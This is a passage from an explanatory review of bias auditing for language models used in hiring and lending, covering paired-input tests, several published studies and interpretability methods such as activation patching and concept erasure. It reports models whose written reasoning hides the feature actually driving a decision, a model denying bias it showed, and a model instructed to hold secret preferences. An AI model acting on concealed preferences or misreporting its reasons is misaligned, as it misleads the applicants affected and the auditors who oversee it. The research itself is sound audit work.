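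Analyzing the two versions of each application as a pair makes the estimate much more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is then 1.2 to 3.6 points. If the model approves about half of all applications and the auditor instead treats the two versions as unrelated samples, the interval is −0.4 to 5.2 points, which includes zero.

McNemar's test detects only a net effect. Suppose a hiring model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. It might then accept only the woman in 120 pairs and only the man in another 120, and the statistic would be zero. To check for this, the auditor could run the model twice on each application without changing it. If far fewer than 240 decisions differ between the two runs, sex is affecting individual decisions in both directions.

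When a model returns a score, the auditor can also average the differences in score. If a different address adds 3 points, as in the earlier example, the decision flips only for applicants no more than 3 points below the cut-off. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, recommends measuring the change in score as well as the flips. He also tried to identify the flipped decisions from the share of each explanation that came from protected features. This did worse than chance on census data because it ignored how close each person was to the cut-off.

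### Searching for features that nobody listed

An auditor usually chooses the features to test in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step too. They looked for features that changed a model's decisions but were rarely cited in the reasoning it generated before deciding. The models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit students to a university (1,500 synthetic applications). The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks, who had already found effects of race and gender by hand.

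The procedure works as follows:

1. Software groups similar applications and selects 30 of them. OpenAI's o3 model reads these and suggests features that might influence a decision, without seeing any decisions by the model under test.
2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
3. A third language model checks up to 100 pairs per feature for unrelated changes. The feature is kept if at least 75% of the pairs are acceptable.
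4. The model under test judges the original applications. If its reasoning cites the feature in more than 30% of them, the feature is dropped.
5. The model judges the edited pairs in stages, starting with about 200 and doubling the number each time. McNemar's test uses a stricter threshold when there are more features to test, and also at early stages, to limit false alarms.
6. A further language model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. A feature that more than 30% of them cite is dropped.

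The latest version of *Biases in the Blind Spot* covers seven models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. An abstract on the conference website mentions six because Grok 4.1 Fast was added later.

The table gives one example of each main kind of effect:

| Version with more approvals | Model | Task | Gap in percentage points | Reasoning in flipped pairs that cited the feature |
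|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion, not majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Minority ethnicity, not majority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone, not casual tone | Gemma 3 27B | Loan | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Flawless English, not frequent errors | Gemma 3 12B | Loan | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Fluent Spanish, not no mention of Spanish | QwQ-32B | Hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
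| Female, not male | Gemini 2.5 Flash | University | 4.3 | 10.9% |

For religion, the published gap and p-value imply that the decision differed within about 355 of the 2,500 pairs, roughly 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The reasoning in one version was that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable concern, and in the other that good credit outweighed them.

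Good English raised approvals by 4.8 points for Gemma 3 27B and 2.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a formal tone raised them by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B. Five of the seven models showed gender effects in hiring, and five showed them in loan decisions. All the reported gender effects favoured women, and all the reported racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities.

The reported effects average 3.4 points. About a third have published confidence intervals that include zero, although they passed a strict McNemar's test. This is probably because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method for unrelated samples, which makes them too wide.

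The effect of Spanish could reflect a preference for applicants who speak several languages. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this by adding other languages to résumés for four models, with 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by −2.5 to +2.0 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 0 to 2.5 in the others. This suggests that the models were partly responding to ethnic associations, but the samples were small and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, which showed the original effect.

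### What the reasoning cited

In another pair, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application identified him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning described the income as suspiciously high for a janitor and raised possible fraud. When it identified him as African American, the reasoning described the same income as strong, and the model approved the loan. Someone who read only one of these explanations would not have learned from it that ethnicity had an effect.

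Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic features much more often than GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it cited race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes said an applicant would add diversity. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned a trait only to call it irrelevant, and the procedure counted this as citing the trait.

A feature's absence from the results therefore doesn't show that a model ignores it. For the original six models, about 83% of the feature-and-model combinations without a reported effect were left out because the reasoning cited the feature too often. More than half of these were dropped before any test of their effect. Some of the cited features had large effects. Living near the job raised the interview rate by 20 points, and good English raised it by 21.5 points in a follow-up hiring test.

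To test the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But in the secret cases, the model was told to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, so this test provides little evidence about whether the procedure can detect effects of 3 or 4 points.

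Repeating the loan audit five times with Gemma 3 12B gave a better measure of the audit's reliability for small effects. Gender appeared in all five runs, English proficiency in four and minority ethnicity in two. Whenever a feature appeared in more than one run, the model favoured the same group. The measured effect also depended on the exact edits. When a language model rewrote the résumés three times to test the same gender feature, the effects were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

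### Race in mortgage applications

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) started from real American mortgage applications. According to the August 2025 version, they varied the applicant's race and credit score, kept everything else the same, and asked each model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

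When the application stated the applicant's race, the models recommended rejection more often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same details, and they also suggested charging Black applicants more interest. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. With GPT-4 Turbo, the gaps were larger for people with low credit scores:

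| Applicants | Gap in approval rates | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Low credit score | 13.3 percentage points | 0.47 percentage points |

The approval gap might be larger for weaker applicants because more of them are near the cut-off. Interest rates have no cut-off, so this cannot explain why the gap in rates is also larger for them.

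Real applications often reveal race less directly, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the experiment with names that people perceive as Black or white, and with cities that have larger or smaller Black populations. They found disparities both times, which means that removing the field for race would not have made the models ignore race.

Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approvals and reduced its average gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points, even though the application still stated the applicant's race. An audit of a language model is valid only for the instructions used in the audit, so a lender that rewrites its instructions should test the model again. Asking the model whether it would discriminate can't replace testing it. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, it replied that it used objective criteria and did not consider personal characteristics.

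Bowen and colleagues also examined a separate set of approved mortgages and found no significant difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless recommended higher rates for Black borrowers when the prompt included their race, even after adjustment for credit quality. When the prompt omitted race, the gap disappeared after the same adjustment.

This suggests that race did not help predict delinquency among these borrowers, so the higher rates are hard to justify even as a way to make money. But the comparison is observational and covers only people whom lenders had approved. If lenders had required stronger applications from Black borrowers, similar delinquency after approval would not imply similar risk among all applicants.

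### Disagreement between audits

Bowen and colleagues found effects against Black applicants, while Arcuschin and colleagues found effects in favour of minorities. The two studies used different models, applications and instructions, any of which could contribute to the difference. Model age is unlikely to explain all of it. GPT-3.5 is older than GPT-4 Turbo, yet on Arcuschin and colleagues' synthetic loan applications its approval rate was 5.0 points higher for applicants described as Black than for those described as white. Running both sets of applications through the same models would help separate these explanations.

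Hiring audits also disagree. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that white-associated names won 85% of comparisons. The systems they tested ranked résumés by how closely each résumé's numerical representation matched the job, rather than by asking a chatbot for a decision. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found advantages for female and Black candidates but a penalty for disabled candidates.

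Arcuschin and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* provides some evidence for this. It found that the later training that shapes a model's behaviour made the demographic effects larger. This training does not favour every disadvantaged group, since disabled candidates were penalised. Similarly, *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which compared models from ten providers, found that later training made models better at choosing applicants by skills and experience but 3.6% less likely to hire older workers. If many employers use models with the same tendency, an older applicant could face it at every one of them.

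*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups in Gemma and Llama models, but audits can easily miss small effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated that an audit of 800 pairs, where the decision flips in 20% of them, has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.4 percentage points at the usual 5% significance threshold. Many of the effects they reported were smaller than that.

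Even recent audits often test old models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. The newest model named in this section is Grok 4.1 Fast, from November 2025. Because results differ so much between models, these audits are a weak guide to models released in late 2026.

### Glasses and bookshelves

Journalists have tested hiring software in a similar way. Inverse describes an experiment by Bavarian Broadcasting on software from the Munich company Retorio, which uses videos of job applicants to score five personality traits, including conscientiousness and agreeableness. One applicant appeared in front of a fake bookshelf. The journalists found that the background, the applicant's clothes and a pair of glasses could all change the scores.

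It is unusually easy to tell what these changes do in the world, because putting on glasses does not change anyone's personality. Adding a fake bookshelf to a video does not change the applicant either, though a real one might carry some information about its owner, as an address does about wealth. So if the effects are real, these dependencies are spurious. The evidence for them would be weaker if two videos with the same background also received different scores. Even a perfect personality score might predict job performance poorly.

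### Biases that form during use

A model can also acquire a spurious dependence after an audit. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model chooses one of four applicants for a job, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It is then told whether the hire succeeded. The goal is to make as many successful hires as possible.

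The jobs fall into four types, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, regardless of group, so any dependence of the hiring decisions on group is spurious by design.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the decision-maker concentrated each group in particular types of job. If pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j, the group's score is

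2 + Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

A group spread evenly over the four types scores 0, a group split equally between two types scores 1, and a group confined to one type scores 2. The final measure is the average score across groups and 30 repetitions of the game. Random assignment gives about 0.25 rather than 0, because a small number of hires is rarely spread perfectly evenly.

| Decision-maker | Average score |
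|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each choice | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Newer and larger models generally separated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, the older model, which scored at about the level of random assignment.

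The separation comes from too little exploration. Since 90% of hires succeed, the first Tufa doctor will probably do well, and the model then has little reason to try a doctor from another group. An early failure can also steer the model away from a group. In an example from Tech Brew, a model was told that one of its hires had not made a good doctor. It then avoided hiring doctors from that person's group and hired the group's members as janitors.

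The groups ended up in different jobs in different repetitions, which suggests that the models learned the associations from chance results during the game, not from their training data. A paired-input audit before the first round would probably have found little. After the game, changing "Tufa" to "Weki" might have changed many decisions, but in a direction that varied between repetitions, so an auditor who averaged over all of them could have missed the effect. The employer's results would not have revealed it either, since every way of filling the jobs has the same expected success rate.

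Asking the models to reason first helped only slightly in most cases, and making their answers more random usually did not help significantly. Cutting the success rate to 10% led models to try more groups, though the effect varied. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. Including diversity in the model's stated objective was the most reliable remedy.

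In the game, the model gets immediate feedback and has a record of every earlier hire. Many screening systems instead evaluate each résumé separately and receive no data on how hires turned out, so they could not form a bias in this way. The risk applies to systems that keep records of past applicants and their results.

### What the edited feature represents

Even when an edit changes the model's output, it may be unclear which feature was responsible. A name can signal class and age as well as race. If the Black-sounding names in an audit are more common among poorer families than the white-sounding ones, the measured gap could partly reflect class. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many names that people associate with similar classes and ages. They can also state the applicant's race outright, as Bowen and colleagues did, though few real applications do so. The effect of changing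 an applicant's city is even harder to attribute to one feature, because cities also differ in house prices and local jobs.

Some features are hard to change without changing others. To make job applicants seem older, Arcuschin and colleagues' software added jobs from twenty years earlier, which also made the applicants more experienced. The quality check rejected this feature, and it rejected résumé length because the longer versions listed more achievements. It removed 42% of the features it checked. These removals make the remaining results more credible, but the audit provides no evidence about the removed features.

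An edited application may also describe a rare combination of traits. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that one of their examples, a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia, is unlikely. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, make a similar point about changing an applicant's race but not their zip code, because American neighbourhoods are often segregated. They instead match each applicant with a real person from another group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome.

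Matching guarantees realistic applicants, but the two people in a pair may differ in many other ways, so race may not be the reason the model's outputs for them differ. Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that their matches show causal effects. Editing is better for testing whether a model can respond to race, while matching better represents the applicants the model will be used on. An effect that appears only in implausible applications may matter little in practice.

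Swapping names can also miss bias introduced when a résumé was written. In *Exploring Covert Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT-4o wrote résumés for candidates from ethnic minorities and from the majority. After the researchers removed all identifying details, the majority candidates' résumés won 80% of the direct comparisons. Race had already affected the content, so an auditor who changed only the names on the finished résumés might find no effect of race on selection. Authorship can also affect selection by itself. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, Xu and colleagues analysed more than 2,200 résumés and found that language models consistently preferred résumés they had generated to résumés written by people.

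Barach's method changes a list of protected traits and their known proxies all at once, but it cannot detect the influence of a proxy missing from the list. Correcting the decisions it flagged narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features he had classed as legitimate qualifications, which carried some information about the protected traits.

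### Dependence without evidence about the outcome

A paired-input audit changes a feature in an application without changing the applicant, so it can show that the feature affects the model's decision, but not whether it affects repayment or job performance.

Whether a dependence is spurious may depend on how we describe the feature. Suppose a model approves fewer loans when the application contains grammatical errors. Correcting the errors would not make the applicant more likely to repay, so the dependence on the wording is spurious. But if we describe the feature as English proficiency, the dependence could be partly genuine, because better English might help the applicant find a better-paid job and repay the loan. The audit's results would be the same under either description. Arcuschin and colleagues recognise this limit. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, and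 leave it to others to judge whether a particular effect is legitimate.

One reply is that, for protected traits, dependence alone may justify an objection. Popoola and Sheppard note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating people differently because of a protected trait, even when the outcomes appear equal. Someone who objects to a model's use of race therefore does not have to show that race has no effect on repayment. They also avoid the hard question of what it would mean to change a person's race in the world. The reply applies whichever group benefits, so it covers the effects in favour of women and minorities as well as those against Black mortgage applicants.

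The reply is strongest when the application states the trait and nothing else changes. If the audit varies names or cities instead, the auditor first has to show that the model was responding to race rather than to class or local house prices. The reply also does not cover features with no legal protection, such as a casual tone. An applicant who objects to the use of such a feature needs evidence about repayment, just as Behm needed reports from his earlier jobs.

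## Interventions on a model's internal representations

In a paired-input audit, changing the name on a résumé can change the applicant's apparent race, class and age together. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead keep the résumé the same and change what the model computes from it. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists layer by layer until it produces an output. The numbers are called activations, and the list at one layer and position is called a state. If the model represents an applicant's race in an identifiable part of these states, a researcher can edit that part and leave most of the rest unchanged.

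Such an edit is an intervention on a variable inside the program. It does nothing to the applicant.

### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching combines two runs of a model. Suppose a résumé-screening model reads the same résumé twice, once with the name Todd Baker and once with the name Tamika Williams. The log odds of "yes" over "no" are −0.4 for Baker and 0.6 for Williams, which correspond to a 40% and a 65% chance of an interview. The researcher proceeds as follows:

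1. Run the model on the Williams résumé and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Baker résumé up to a chosen layer, say the tenth.
3. Replace the state at one position, such as the surname, with the saved state from the Williams run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of the ordinary Baker run.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of an activation a on an output measure m as

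m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x),

where x is the input and a′ is the value from the other run. If the log odds rise from −0.4 to −0.1, the effect is 0.3, out of a total difference of 1.0 between the two résumés. By the tenth layer, the model may already have copied information about the name to other positions. Replacing the states at every position in the layer would produce the full difference, because the later layers read nothing else. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an example with two movie reviews that differ in two words. Patching either word alone in an early layer moved the model's answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

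A whole state still contains everything the name conveyed, including any hint of class. A more selective patch copies only one direction, a weighted combination of the numbers in the state. If h is the Baker state, h′ is the Williams state and d is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

h + (d·(h′ − h))d.

The dot product measures how far apart the two states are along d. The patch closes that distance and changes nothing at right angles to d.

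### Erasing a concept

Patching transfers one applicant's value to another. Concept erasure removes the difference between applicants, so the later layers can't use it. A common way to find a direction for race is to average the model's activations over many texts about white people, do the same for texts about Black people, and subtract one average from the other.

The simplest erasure sets every state's value along this direction to zero. But zero may be far from anything the model normally produces. Suppose white applicants average 5 along the direction and Black applicants average 3. Moving everyone to 4, the midpoint, removes the difference with a much smaller change. If u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint, a state v becomes

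v − (v·u − b)u.

An applicant at 5.2 moves down by 1.2, and one at 2.9 moves up by 1.1.

A direction can reveal race without the model using it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that help a separate classifier read a concept from a model's activations with the features that the model's own output is sensitive to. It removes each set in turn, along with random sets of the same size as a control. An audit can also miss differences that exist inside the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* derives a direction for expertise by comparing relevant and irrelevant résumés, finds that adding or subtracting it changes the models' hiring decisions, and concludes that behavioural tests often understate the distinctions a model encodes.

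### Company details and hiring bias

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used erasure to reduce bias in hiring decisions. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés for information technology jobs to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement on fair hiring.

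The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, all four open models they tested favoured Black candidates, by up to 11.6 percentage points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also favoured Black candidates, by 6.6 to 8.9 points.

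The gaps also depended on other parts of the prompt. When the commercial models had to give brief reasoning before deciding, the racial gap largely disappeared. It returned when the prompt also limited interviews to about the top 10% of candidates, though race and gender never appeared in the reasoning. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in that test because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone.)

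Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting it left gaps of similar size. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* points to training instead. It reports that the later stages shifted models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and those of race and gender in the opposite direction. Later audits have found smaller racial gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models, and those from 2024 onwards showed either no racial gap or one of at most 3.0 points in favour of Black candidates.

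For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of short, artificial scenarios. They scaled each direction to account for some activations varying much more than others. They then moved every state to the midpoint along both directions, at every position and in every layer. This requires access to a model's activations, so they used the four open models. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates.

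| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta details | Race, after edit | Gender, Meta details | Gender, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

Some gaps are larger than the averages. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another. These gaps partly cancel in the average over four instructions, but an employer would normally use only one.

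The edit also worked when race was less explicit. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni group. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory by 2.3 to 7.6 points. After the edit, the average gaps ranged from 1.0 point in favour of the historically Black colleges to 2.1 points against them. A college also signals prestige and region, so the original gap alone would be weak evidence that the models responded to race. Race is a more likely explanation because the edit removed most of the gap using a direction derived from other texts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the direction reflects whatever differed between the two groups in those texts. If the names in those texts also suggested different social classes, the direction may partly encode class.

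The edit had side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Gemma-2 and Mistral, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. With the Meta details, the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes come mainly from correcting bias, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. The model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Because both rates rose, the edit must have changed something besides the difference between the groups. Without data on how the candidates would have performed, nobody can tell whether the new decisions were better.

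### Predicting occupation from biographies

A concept is harder to erase when it is closely related to the target. Many researchers study this by predicting people's occupations from online biographies, using a dataset that *Bias in Bios* (2019) introduced. That paper found that deleting explicit signs of gender, such as "he" and "she", did not remove the gender gaps in classifiers' accuracy.

In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) measured how much gender information remains after such deletions. A RoBERTa model identified gender from the original biographies with 99% accuracy. After they replaced first names with "Sam" and made other explicitly gendered words neutral, a RoBERTa model trained on the new texts still reached 90%.

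They therefore edited the model's final internal representation instead. They split it into 20 components, which they call concepts, and measured how much each one affected predictions of gender and of occupation. They then removed the concepts that mattered most for gender relative to occupation and retrained the last part of the classifier. Three of the concepts in RoBERTa show the difficulty:

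| Concept | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | Apparent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | Words such as "he" and "she" |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | Occupations with mostly men or mostly women, such as software engineer and dietitian |
| 19 | 12% | 33% | The occupation of professor |

Removing the first concept does little harm, but removing the eighth also removes information about people's occupations. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may be inherently entangled in this way.

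Many occupations are unbalanced by gender, so someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess their gender with 62% accuracy. A representation that identified every occupation perfectly would allow at least that accuracy, so no method could push it lower without causing some mistakes about occupation.

Jourdan and colleagues used a small neural network to test whether information about gender remained. Several earlier methods hid gender from linear classifiers, which use only weighted sums of the activations, but the network could still recover it. Their own method left less information about gender for the network to recover, with a similar loss of accuracy on occupation. They say that no model can recover what the method deletes. This is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones can still carry information about gender, as concept 19 does.

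Stronger erasure can reduce accuracy on other tasks much more. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), increasingly strong settings cut the accuracy of predicting gender from 64.1% to 54.0%. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), 53.7% of the biographies are of men, so 54.0% is hardly better than always guessing "male". Over the same range of settings, the accuracy of predicting occupation fell from 70.2% to 54.2%.

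*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes an erasure method that preserves the representation's correlation with the target. The method tends to preserve accuracy better when the concept and the target are strongly correlated. But it preserves correlations with the target whether they come from a cause or from a proxy.

### Choosing features with sparse autoencoders

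The methods so far require someone to name the concept in advance and supply labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody has named. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It approximates a state x as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each vᵢ is a fixed direction and each fᵢ is the strength of one feature. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given text. A person can then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents. People whom Marks and colleagues recruited online rated such features as much easier to interpret than individual neurons. The approximation is imperfect. In their autoencoders, the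 part left out accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations.

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. Its training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession agreed in every case, which is the underspecification problem described earlier. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues calculated which features most affected its accuracy and found 67. A person inspected each one and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as one that promoted language associated with women.

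They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if the two were unrelated. The last column shows the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
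| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair worked almost as well as training on balanced data, though it used none. The person who sorted the features supplied the information that balanced data would have provided. The sorting was easy because the two professions have familiar stereotypes and there were only 67 features to read.

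Later work has partly automated the process. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied a similar method to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and used a language model to judge the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a faster method that needs fewer features on the biographies task. Automated judging still depends on knowledge of what is relevant to the target.

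### Matching a network to a simple causal model

Researchers often want to know how a model reaches a decision, as well as which concepts affect it. Causal abstraction is a standard for explanations of this process. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some mapping between their variables, matching interventions have matching effects.

Suppose someone proposes that a screening model estimates each applicant's skill, reads the required level from the job description, and accepts anyone who meets it. The model rejects two applications, one with skill 4 and a requirement of 6, the other with skill 8 and a requirement of 9. If the proposal is right, changing the first applicant's skill to 8 inside the model should lead to acceptance, because 8 exceeds 6. To test this, we copy the part of the network's state that supposedly represents skill from the second run into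 the first. If the network now accepts, the proposal has passed one test. Copying the entire state would have produced another rejection, so acceptance suggests that we moved skill separately from the requirement.

The network's output has to match the account's prediction for every such pair. In practice, researchers report the share of pairs that match, known as interchange-intervention accuracy. They often find the relevant part of the network with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the outputs the account predicts.

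### Hidden pathways and flexible maps

A direction trained to produce the expected answer may be one that the network does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrated this with a tiny network. In a version of that network, an input x feeds into three hidden units. The first, h₁, equals x but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, is always 0 but would affect the output if it were active. The third, h₃, equals x and determines the output, which is 2h₂ + h₃.

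With x = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With x = 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. We then patch the first run along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Their sum has to rise from 1 to 3, so the patch adds 1 to each, giving (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had patched h₃. The patch used the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to change h₂, which does but is normally 0. One way to detect this is to repeat the patch using only the part of the direction that can affect the output. Here that part is h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch no longer changes the output.

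In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a patch that uses a disconnected direction is not necessarily misleading, because a network's genuine representation of a concept may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that interventions often produce states unlike the model's normal ones, but that this is harmful only if it changes how the later layers reach their answer.

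Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, objected more generally that causal abstraction requires a map between a network and the algorithm proposed to explain it, but does not limit the map's complexity. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained such maps on untrained language models with random weights, and the maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on a task of identifying which person in a sentence is the recipient. Restricting the maps to linear functions prevents this trivial result, but assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, which is not always true.

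A linear map does not guarantee a correct account either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a made-up grammar rule under which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. The model they studied did not follow this rule, but they still found a linear map through which patching the subject's gender changed the verb. The map linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated one that controls whether verbs are singular or plural. In a more realistic case, they found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to represent carrying the one in addition. Patching it changed the answers as expected, but removing it reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it seemed hardly necessary.

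Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often interventions succeed through the wrong pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, and these pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts. When the pathways caused unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search on a task of choosing "he" or "she" came mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such unusual activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task when the search could not use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The problem may be rare in some models, but the test for unusual activity is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only their combination is unusual.

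Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why patching a learned direction can change the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. In one small model, a single direction had 3.0 times the effect of replacing the entire input. The effects of the separate parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the other parts must have changed the output in the opposite direction by about 2.0 times that effect. Training that rewards a larger effect selects such directions. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state for comparison.

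*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes further safeguards, such as assigning each part of the network to only one variable and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

These objections apply less to Karvonen and Marks than to studies that train a direction to produce a particular answer. They computed their directions as differences between averages on separate data and did not train them to reduce the hiring gap. But they edited every layer and position, which could still have produced unusual internal states. Gemma-3 12B's higher acceptance rate may be a sign of this.

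### Deciding what to erase

Even a perfect internal intervention would show only what causes the model's output. The lender's model was the same in the world where phone price affected repayment and the world where it did not, so its internal states and the result of every patch or erasure would also be the same.

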